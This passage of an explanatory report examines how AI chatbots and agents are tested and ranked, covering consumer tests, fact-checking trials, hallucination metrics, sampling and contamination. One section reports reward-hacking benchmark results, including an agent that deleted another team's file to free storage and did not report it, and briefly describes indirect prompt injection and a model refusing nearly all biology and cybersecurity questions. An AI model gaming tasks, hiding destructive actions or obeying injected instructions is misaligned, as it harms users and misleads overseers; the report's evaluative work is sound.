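Microsoft then announced in a press release that Copilot had earned a "Good" overall. The release listed Copilot's marks for health questions (5.6), creative tasks (5.3), Swiss law (5.1), everyday tasks (5.0), and news, science and technology (4.9 each). It did not give Copilot's rank or any marks for the other nine chatbots, so readers can't tell from it whether 5.6 for health was the best mark of the ten or the worst.

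Microsoft did link to SRF's comparison, so a reader who knows German could look up the rest. The release also mentions guidance on where Copilot could improve on "more complex tasks", which suggests that it had weaker marks in categories that Microsoft left out. A company can easily turn a good result in an independent comparison into an advert, and many readers will see only the advert. This isn't a fault in FHNW's test, but testers can reduce the problem by making a company state its rank and the number of products tested whenever it uses the result, for example as a condition of a logo licence.

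Stiftung Warentest published a much narrower test in August 2026. According to Kurier's *ChatGPT als Arzt?* (2026), the organisation described typical symptoms of five illnesses to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The illnesses were a slipped disc, angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart), depression, a bladder infection and restless legs syndrome. Specialist doctors and a psychotherapist judged the replies.

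ChatGPT came first. It recognised all five illnesses, gave suitable advice and urged quick medical help in the urgent cases. Claude and DeepSeek came next. All five assistants responded properly to a mention of suicidal thoughts, and Claude also showed buttons for calling a crisis line.

ChatGPT had come second from last in Which?'s first test and joint last in its second, so this is another contradiction between rankings, this time from two well-run organisations. The difference in tasks probably explains it. An assistant could be good at questions about the symptoms of angina, which are much the same in every country and every year, but poor at questions about British tax allowances and savings rates, which are local and change often.

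Five illnesses are also a small sample, and the testers described typical symptoms. Kurier notes that a missing detail can lead to a wrong answer, and real patients leave things out. The test gives some evidence about how well these assistants recognise a clearly described common illness, but less about how they respond to a vague message such as "my chest feels funny" from a worried person.

Stiftung Warentest also looked at the handling of personal data. DeepSeek was among the best three for its answers, but German data protection officials advise against using it.

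### What carries over to assistants

A laboratory that buys a kettle can keep it and test it again months later if the maker disputes the result. It may not be able to repeat a test on the same version of an AI assistant, because the assistant runs on its company's computers and the company can change it overnight without telling anyone.

Consumer bodies already test things that change. Stiftung Warentest's finance magazine compares loans and savings rates every month in a database, because last year's best savings account may be a poor one now. AI assistants change too, so the rules for testing services suit them better than the rules for testing products such as kettles. A comparison of assistants should have a date in the headline and a plan for the next round of tests.

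Anonymous purchase can be applied to AI fairly well. The tester should open an ordinary account and use the consumer product. Which? used a clean browser for a similar reason, to keep earlier questions from influencing later replies. Accepting special access from the company, such as a free premium account or an unreleased version, is like testing a kettle that the manufacturer picked out. Companies' private tests on Arena raise a similar concern.

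Testing an AI system is less anonymous than testing a kettle bought in a shop, because the AI company receives every test question, while the kettle maker doesn't see the laboratory tests. A company looking for testers might notice forty consumer questions from one address in one afternoon. There is no sign that any company did this to Which?, but testers could lower the risk by spreading the questions over several accounts and days.

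A written programme is as useful for testing AI assistants as for testing kettles, but the tester has to keep more of it secret. A manufacturer that learns a laboratory will measure how fast a kettle boils can build a faster kettle, which benefits its customers. But if an AI company learns the 40 questions, it can correct those 40 answers without improving the rest of the product. Outside advisers can discuss the subjects, the marking criteria and a few sample questions without seeing the real ones, which is particularly important if they work for AI companies.

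Testers also need to take care with advance notice. In 2026 Google told Which? that it had not been able to see the searches or responses in question. If so, Google had to respond to criticism of replies it hadn't read. Stiftung Warentest's practice with measurements would work better. After asking the last question, the tester could send each company its assistant's replies, with the time and settings of each, and invite factual corrections. A company might show that a setting was wrong or that an expert had misread a rule.

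But a company shouldn't be able to remove a bad answer by running the question again and getting a good one. When companies objected that they had got different answers, Wilson replied that if Which? could get a bad answer, anybody could. He argued that even if only one user in 10 or 20 gets such an answer, that is still a lot of people.

He is right about the danger. One harmful reply is enough to show that an assistant can give harmful replies, just as one exploding kettle is enough to justify a warning. A ranking requires more replies from each assistant. If Copilot gives a bad answer to one user in 20 and ChatGPT to one in 10, a single reply from each may well show no difference, or put them in the wrong order. Which?'s examples of bad advice are therefore stronger evidence than its league tables.

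### Interests and small budgets

Consumer bodies can have a financial interest in the results of their tests even though they sell no adverts. Which? earns money from people who want trustworthy advice, so an assistant that gave such advice free would compete with it. Wilson acknowledged this worry in the podcast, explaining that people who searched Google might once have ended up on Which?'s website, whereas now an AI Overview may answer them first. He also joked that a score of 100 out of 100 would have been bad news for him.

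Which? presented the 2026 test as a contest between its journalists and the chatbots, and the same journalists marked the answers. In 2025 it criticised Copilot for citing Which? but then following other research. Which?'s advice may well have been better, but an organisation that marks answers partly against its own recommendations should expect people to question whether it was.

This interest would probably lower all the assistants' scores by a similar amount. It gives Which? no obvious reason to rank Gemini above Perplexity, so the ranking is less likely to be biased than the overall verdict that none of the assistants is good enough.

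Consumer Reports has a more direct interest. Its *Making Conversation* announced the full release of AskCR, the organisation's own AI adviser for members, after ten months of testing with more than 200,000 users. AskCR draws on the organisation's product research and carries no adverts, which Consumer Reports contrasts with many of the alternatives. If Consumer Reports ranked AI shopping advisers, it would be marking its own product's competitors, and its own product too if it included AskCR. An outside laboratory with outside markers would be a better choice for that test.

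Money is the other limit. Expert marking takes time, which keeps tests with human experts small. If a specialist needs ten minutes to check a reply properly, the 228 replies in Which?'s first test would take 38 hours. FHNW's 331 tasks for ten chatbots produce 3,310 replies, which would take about 550 hours. The automated benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, with its 58,752 replies, would take nearly 9,800 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person.

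A small test can still be worth publishing, because experts notice problems that a simple answer key could miss. For example, experts at Which? spotted links to tax-refund companies with high fees next to the free government service.

Disclosure lets other people judge how far to trust a result, though it doesn't remove a conflict of interest or pay for more questions. Readers can see the problem with AI Overviews only because Which? printed the number 28 in its notes. Because Which? published all five marks, anyone can leave out the ethical responsibility mark and recalculate the 2026 ranking. Relum's coverage gave too little information to explain why its scores contradicted their stated weights.

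Which? could go further by publishing the full replies with the experts' marks, at least for questions it doesn't plan to reuse. Another pensions expert could then mark the same replies and check whether the ranking stayed the same. Which? could also state whether the markers knew which assistant had written each reply, and whether any of the companies tested pay it for endorsements. Those details would add perhaps a page to the methods section and take very little work compared with the marking.

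## Deciding what is tested: product, version and meaning of reliability

"ChatGPT" can mean the free app, one of several paid plans, or a model accessed through the API, and OpenAI keeps changing all of them. Before asking any questions, a tester has to choose the product, record its current state, and define "reliable".

### What to write down

| Condition | What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
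| Route | App, website or API | The API leaves out the company's instructions for the app and may leave out search |
| Plan | Free, or the name and price of the paid plan | Paying users often get a stronger model |
| Model version | The name on the screen, or the full name in the API | One product name can cover several models |
| Effort | Any setting such as "fast", "thinking" or "high" | It controls how long the model works before it answers |
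| Web search | On, off, or left to the assistant | Without it, the assistant can't look up recent facts |
| Location and language | Country of the internet connection, language of the question | Rules and prices differ between countries |
| Memory | On or off, plus any saved instructions | Earlier chats can influence later replies |
| Form of the question | Typed text, link or uploaded file | The assistant may be unable to open a link |
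| Date | Day and time of every reply | Companies change their products without notice |

A ranking for the public should normally test the consumer app with the settings a new user gets, since most readers will probably never change them. But if one app searches the web by default and another doesn't, the test partly compares default settings. Turning search on in every app would better show what the products can do, but it would be less accurate about what people get. A tester with enough money can run both versions and print two tables. Otherwise, the tester should use the defaults and say so directly under the title.

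Plans that cost the same can offer models of different ability. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von KI-Chatbots*, a comparison of chatbot subscriptions, lists the most capable model that each plan supported in summer 2026. For $20 a month, ChatGPT Plus offered GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Pro offered Claude Opus 5, and Google AI Pro offered Gemini 3.6 Flash. These models scored about 59, 61 and 50 on the firm's general index of ability. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so testing the $20 plans would have been a fair way to compare what $20 buys, but not to judge Google's best model.

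Perplexity Pro's top model in the same list was GPT-5.6 Terra, which is also from OpenAI. A ranking that put Perplexity above ChatGPT that summer might therefore have compared two OpenAI models with different search systems. Artificial Analysis says it uses AI to collect some of these details, so a tester should confirm them in the app.

Testers can easily overlook memory features. In that list, ChatGPT Plus and Google AI Pro both had one, while Claude Pro's entry showed only a history of past chats. If someone puts 40 test questions to one account with memory on, the reply to question 40 may depend on the 39 before it. Using a new account with memory off, and starting a new chat for each question, avoids most of this problem.

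### Full Fact's 39 errors

In a 2026 trial, the tester and a company disagreed about which product had been tested. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking AI models in February about claims it was about to fact-check publicly. The reporter writing each article drafted a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publication. Full Fact asked again afterwards to see whether the models used the article.

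In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as genuine. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defences. Grok and ChatGPT said a fire in Glasgow had happened in Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT named an Israeli news outlet, a street and a date in October 2024 in support.

Some errors had little to do with the question. Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that no such reports existed, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. Its links led to the kind of fake news article that Full Fact often debunks.

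Publishing the fact checks helped, but not always. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected itself, but two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then incorrectly stated that he wasn't the mayor.

The 39 errors are entries in a list, 33 from before publication and 6 from after it, and one entry can cover several models. Counting each model separately gives 67 wrong answers:

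| Model | Entries before publication | Entries after publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

Full Fact's results shouldn't be used to rank the models, even though Grok appears at the bottom, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked or whether every model got every question. Twenty-three errors would be dreadful in 60 questions but quite good in 1,000, given how hard these claims are to check. The trial does show that all five models sometimes identify fakes as genuine, and Full Fact mainly uses it to argue that people shouldn't rely on chatbots to check facts.

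OpenAI and Google objected to the choice of product. OpenAI said Full Fact had used the API and so hadn't tested the typical consumer ChatGPT. It also said the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video files. Google said the study used "out-of-date Gemini models" through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. X did not reply about Grok.

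Full Fact says outsiders can't tell which version people are using in the apps. It therefore sampled three Gemini models and accessed ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through their APIs without specifying a particular model.

Google's complaint about the models' age makes little difference to the total, but it matters more for judging Google. Without the two Gemini 2.5 models, 35 of the 39 entries would remain, because other models made errors in them too. Gemini models appear in 21 of the entries from before publication, and in 14 of those the 2.5 models were the only Gemini models that made errors. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to Google's most recent generation, made errors in the other seven.

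Google's retest is weak evidence because the company ran it after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the fact checks were probably online. Full Fact had already seen that models often correct their answers once they can find its articles. Someone had to question the Gemini app on the day a fake picture spread to learn what it would have told people then.

OpenAI's objections are stronger. A person who sees a suspicious picture may well upload it, and a model that receives only a link may have to guess what the picture shows. Full Fact's explanation is also a better reason for sampling several models than for avoiding the apps. A tester can test an app without knowing which version it runs, as Which? did by typing into a clean browser. The main advantage of an API is that the tester can name an exact version and return to it later, and Full Fact gave that up for ChatGPT and Grok by not specifying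 one.

Testers should choose between the app and the API based on the claim they want to make. "ChatGPT told our reader this" requires testing the app, while "this version of GPT-5 gets 70% of these questions right" requires testing the API. Testers who use an assistant's name in a headline about an API result can expect the reply that OpenAI gave.

### One name, several versions

Testers need to record the model name shown on the screen, but that name may not identify the version they tested. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The updated model praised poor ideas and validated users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and the app showed the name GPT-4o throughout.

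OpenAI's account of the episode shows how hard such a change is to catch. The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. OpenAI also said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

A comparison that asked half its questions on 24 April and the rest on 27 April would have combined results from two versions of ChatGPT into one score. Finishing in a few days reduces this risk. Asking the same few control questions on the first and last day also helps. A large shift in the answers suggests that the company changed something in between, although small changes will go unnoticed.

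Even a test run on a single day can mix two models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added a "fallback" that can send messages flagged by its safety system to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded it in about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on scientific questions.

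Testers differed in how they scored questions that Fable 5 refused and an older model answered instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, so its score for Fable 5 reflects both models. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

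It is better to print both scores. People using the product receive the fallback answers too, so the blended score is useful to them. A researcher who wants to know what the new model can do shouldn't credit it with the older model's answers. If a consumer ranking has room for only one figure, the blended score is probably the right one, with a note of how often the fallback occurred.

### What "reliable" can mean

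After settling on a product, the tester has to choose what to measure. For questions with a known answer, the basic measures are accuracy, error rate and abstention rate, plus a separate count of partly right answers if the marking allows them.

Testers can separately measure whether an assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers a well-calibrated assistant gives with 90% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, testers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose an assistant gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 15 points and zero. Since the first group contains 60 of the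 100 answers, the weighted average is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

Good calibration alone doesn't make an assistant useful. In this example the assistant got 69 of 100 answers right. If it had attached "69% sure" to every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but the user couldn't have told which 31 answers to check. Calibration error is also hard to measure in consumer apps, which mostly express doubt in words. A tester can ask for a percentage, but that changes the question, and the number may not match how confident the assistant normally sounds.

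People also expect a reliable assistant to be consistent, which can be tested by asking it the same question several times. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as they would be if an assistant always applied American travel insurance rules to British travellers. But inconsistency is a useful warning, because two contradictory replies can't both be right.

Engineers often use "reliability" to mean uptime, which matters to a company that builds its customer service on an assistant. A ranking should report uptime separately from accuracy, because users notice an outage at once but may never notice a false answer. Relum's risk score is an example of what can go wrong when a ranking merges the two.

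### Three leaders on one benchmark

The choice of measure can change the winner even when the models, questions and marking stay the same. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, is a convenient example because the firm publishes several measures side by side. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. The benchmark measures what a model can recall, so its results describe models and may not apply to apps that search the web.

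Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the current results, on a version from October 2026 with the easiest, "saturated" questions removed. The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%). The developer of any of the three could therefore issue a press release calling its model the best on this benchmark.

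Most of the other figures can be worked out from the published ones. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on 68 − 46 = 22%. Its hallucination rate is the 22% it got wrong divided by the 32% it did not answer correctly, or about 70%. A reader who sees "hallucination rate: 70%" will probably think that 70% of the model's answers were false, when the real share was about a quarter (22 of every 90 answers).

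Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 58.6%, with about 4.6% of all questions answered wrongly. Argon isn't in the top three for net score, so its net score is at most 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is at most about 49%.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
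| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 58.6% | about 4.6% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 49% | about 2% to 4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Someone who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, which gives the correct answer most often. Carbon or Argon looks much safer for someone who can't check.

The hallucination rate is a bad headline figure because it can rise when a model improves. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. If a new version correctly answers 20 of the questions that the old one declined, and nothing else changes, it has 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 declined, and its hallucination rate rises to 20 ÷ 30, or 67%.

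Fable 5.1 is a milder case. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2% and its hallucination rate at 72.6%, against 65.4% and 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Although the hallucination rate rose by nine points, wrong answers rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Right answers also rose by 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level.

A model that knows very little can also have a very low hallucination rate. A model that declines every question, for example, has a rate of zero. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* board in September 2026, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B. Judging by its name, that model has only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models have hundreds or thousands of times more. Testers who publish hallucination rates should print accuracy next to them, or list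 only models that answer a reasonable share of questions correctly.

GPT-6 Astra led that September board with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. On the newer questions, Fable 5.1 is third and GPT-6 Astra is no longer in the top three. Adding new models can lower an old model's rank, but it can't explain why these two changed places, so the change of questions is probably the reason. Effort settings also affect the scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on "high" and 43 on "xhigh", where it works for longer.

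A general ranking preserves few of these distinctions. According to Raschka's article *AA Intelligence Index*, AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' main composite score, and the non-hallucination rate makes up 5%. The other 85% measures things such as coding and office work. The top model on that index may be the most capable on the market, but its rank is weak evidence of how often it makes things up.

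### How scoring rewards guessing

Scoring also affects how companies build models, if they train them to do well on benchmarks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using the example of a person's birthday. If a test counts only right answers, a model that guesses the date will score about once in 365 tries, while one that admits it doesn't know will never score. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three tries it gave three different wrong dates.

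In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts and has little chance of learning one that appears only once in the training text. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows mathematically that if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions. But nearly all the popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", so a company that trained its model to decline would lower the model's ranking.

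With the paper, OpenAI published results for two models on a benchmark of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If a model assigns its answer a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − c(1 − p). Answering therefore beats abstaining only when p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. The model should answer only when p is above 50% if the penalty is 1 point, 75% if it is 3 points and 90% if it is 9 points.

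Applying these penalties to the AA-Omniscience results shows how much depends on them:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if more than | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 0% sure | 68 | 59 |
| 1 point | 50% sure | 46 | 54 |
| 3 points | 75% sure | about 2 | about 45 |
| 9 points | 90% sure | about −130 | about 17 |

The order reverses when the penalty for a wrong answer is slightly more than half a point. The last two rows are a little unfair to Fable 5.1, because the questions didn't state that errors would lose 3 or 9 points, and it might have declined to answer more often if they had. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust. A model whose confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy will still lose points, which is reasonable because the same fault would hurt users.

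No calculation can supply the right penalty for a wrong answer, because the harm ranges from none in a pub quiz to death from a wrong dose of medicine. Declining to answer has drawbacks too, and an assistant that declined half of all ordinary questions would lose most of its users, however honest it was. A tester can choose one penalty for the headline score, explain the choice, and report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers so that readers can apply a different one. The tester has to choose the penalty before the test, because anyone who sets it after seeing the results in the table above can pick the winner.

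### Assistants that act

Many assistants now work as AI agents, meaning models that carry out a task in several steps using tools, for example by searching through files, changing a spreadsheet or cancelling an order. For an agent, the natural equivalent of accuracy is whether it finished the task. This measure is incomplete because an agent can also fail by doing damage along the way or by claiming to have finished when it hasn't.

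*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, drawing on fields such as aviation, where failures have serious consequences. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still works when the wording changes or a tool is faulty. Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it will fail, and safety is how serious its failures are. The researchers tested 14 models on two agent benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The models are old as of December 2026, but the dimensions are still useful.

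A success rate alone isn't enough to describe an agent's reliability. Two imaginary agents both complete, on average, 70% of the same ten office tasks. One always succeeds at the same seven and fails at the other three, so its owner soon learns to do those three by hand. The other has a 70% chance of succeeding at each task every time, so its owner has to check everything, and its chance of completing all ten on a given day is less than 3%.

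The most recent public measure of this kind is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, where an agent games a task instead of doing it properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had rates of 8.0% and 18.6% respectively.

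*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A test that checked only for free space would have counted this as a success.

The gap between the two ends of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. The order of models with similar rates is much less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal reports a confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the result, of 1.2% to 7.8%. An agent could average 0.8% over 25 scenarios by cheating in one run out of five in a single scenario.

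Faisal also writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of "scenarios", but Gray Swan measured the percentage of runs. An agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs might cheat at least once in all 25 scenarios, or it might cheat every time in about 16 of them and never in the rest. The difference matters a lot to someone deciding which jobs to give the agent.

As on AA-Omniscience, the ranking changes with the measure. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on this test. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers may reasonably care more about that result than about cheating.

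Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this market because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also publishes the results for each model and environment, so outsiders can at least look for odd patterns.

An agent that immediately gives up on every task has a cheating rate of zero, just as a model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero. A ranking of agents should therefore report the share of tasks each agent completed properly alongside the share in which it cheated.

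## Choosing questions and keeping them out of training data

A ranking's scores are a good guide for readers only if the test questions resemble the ones readers will ask and the assistants haven't already seen the answers.

### Drawing from real questions

A sampling frame is the list from which a tester draws questions. It stands for a population, such as all the questions that UK adults ask AI assistants about money. The tester should define that population before collecting anything, because the headline claim can cover only that population.

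AI companies have the best record of what people ask, but they rarely share it, so testers have to use substitutes such as search logs, which show what people type into a search engine or a large website. Which? chose its 15 money questions from popular online searches, and the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC also based 30 questions about the news on searches. Popular searches are probably easier than average, because many websites compete to answer them. They are also short. Someone who types "isa limit" into Google might write three sentences to ChatGPT, and a tester who supplies those sentences is partly inventing the question.

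Notes from helpline calls keep the details that searches leave out, such as a missed deadline or a rule the caller has misunderstood. The adviser's reply gives the tester a first draft of the correct answer. But people usually ring a helpline when they are stuck, so these questions are likely to be harder than average. The tester also has to remove anything that could identify the caller.

A survey can reach people who never call helplines. Asking them to paste in their last question to an assistant should work better than asking what they usually ask, because few people remember their usual questions accurately. Some respondents will still leave out questions about debt or an embarrassing illness.

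A sensible comparison combines at least two of these sources and draws questions from each at random. People who pick questions by hand tend to choose interesting ones, or ones they already know an assistant gets wrong.

A purely random draw has a drawback, which is that it includes few of the questions where mistakes matter most. Suppose a wrong answer could do serious harm for one question in ten, such as a question about mixing medicines. A random draw of 200 would contain only about 20 of these. The tester can set quotas instead, with 100 serious questions and 100 everyday ones, and then give each group its real share when calculating the total. Skipping that last step can change the winner, as in this invented example:

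| Assistant | Everyday questions right | Serious questions right | Plain average | Average with real shares (90% and 10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 92% | 60% | 76% | 88.8% |
| B | 88% | 80% | 84% | 87.2% |

Assistant A is slightly better on typical questions, but B is much better on questions about medicines. The tester should report a separate score for each group of questions, since a single total would not show this difference.

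Quotas for subjects and languages work in the same way. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots, tested in seven languages, made more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. In Russian and Chinese, they made a false claim or failed to respond more than half the time. A ranking based only on English questions should be labelled as English-only in its title.

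### Everyday questions and provoking questions

Some testers deliberately choose questions that are likely to produce errors. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard takes ten false claims spreading online and writes three prompts about each. One asks neutrally about the claim, one assumes it is true and asks for details, and one imitates a "malign actor" who wants help producing misinformation. Analysts sort each chatbot's 30 replies into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

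NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a related test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. The test used 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, with one neutral and one leading question about each. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, in English and with web search available. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

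NPR and NewsGuard found similar failure rates, although NPR's headline described the chatbots as doing "surprisingly well" and NewsGuard emphasises how often they repeat falsehoods. A chatbot that debunks 75% of false claims fails on 25%, which is close to NewsGuard's 28%. But the two figures count different things. NPR's includes muddled replies, such as one from Meta AI that presented a false story as a magazine's reporting and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. NewsGuard's includes only replies that repeat the claim, but a third of its prompts were written to imitate a malign actor.

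NewsGuard's 28% therefore measures how 11 chatbots handled ten current hoaxes in one month, averaged over three kinds of user. It does not mean that 28% of the chatbots' answers about the news were false. It may overstate the risk to an ordinary person who asks about a hoax, because few people ask for help spreading one.

The figure also may not hold for other months. The share of replies that repeated a claim or gave no answer fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that the news may explain the drop, since in June false stories appeared faster than the fact checks that chatbots could find.

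NPR's result applies to neutral and leading questions in English about state propaganda in mid-2026, and it may not hold in other languages. When researchers asked in English how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard reports that when DeepSeek was asked a similar question in Mandarin, it cited a Russian state outlet and claimed that more than a third of the population had signed. These were different assistants, so language may not be the only reason their answers differed.

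Google called NPR's questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, and rare questions do have little effect on an average. If one question in 500 concerned such a hoax, and an assistant repeated the hoax 28% of the time, only about one answer in 1,800 would be wrong for this reason. But many of the people who ask will have just seen the hoax and be wondering whether to believe it, so the answers they get still matter. A comparison should list these results in a separate table from the results for everyday questions.

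Comparing chatbots with a non-AI source makes a test designed to provoke failures easier to interpret. NPR put the same questions to four search engines and checked the first page of links. The search results failed to challenge the false narratives more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries shown above the links. Without this comparison, readers couldn't tell whether debunking three-quarters of the claims was a good result.

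Choosing questions by their results can also make a ranking unfair. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, consists of questions that all the models tested at its release had failed. This leaves room for later models to improve, but it lowers the scores of the models used to select the questions. A consumer tester could do the same by accident. If ChatGPT and Gemini each get 80% of questions right and make their mistakes independently, a test made up of questions ChatGPT got wrong will make Gemini look far better.

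### How answers leak

Contamination means that test questions or answers reach a model before or during the test, so that the score partly measures recall. There are three main routes:

1. **Training data.** Someone posts a test online with its answers. An AI company collects the page along with much of the rest of the web, and the model learns to predict its text. When a tester later asks one of the questions, the model can complete the passage from memory.
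2. **Tuning towards a known test.** A company trains its model on many similar questions, or adjusts the model to the answer format. The score rises more than the model's general ability does, even though no test question has entered the training data.
3. **Search during the test.** The assistant looks up the question and finds a page that contains the answer.

An assistant that learned this year's ISA allowance from a government website has learned something useful, and knowing the answer in advance isn't contamination in itself. The score is misleading only if the assistant does better on the test questions than on equally hard questions that have never been part of a test. Measuring contamination therefore requires some new questions to compare with the old ones.

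### A new twin for an old test

GSM8K is a public set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared it with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, and other people solved each one independently to check the answer.

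The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers tested this. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K also each scored about the same on both sets.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The researchers thought these models could probably solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new set.

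All these models are out of date, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a leaked test always produces a false score. A model that has seen the questions may still answer new ones just as well.

### Leaks and faulty questions

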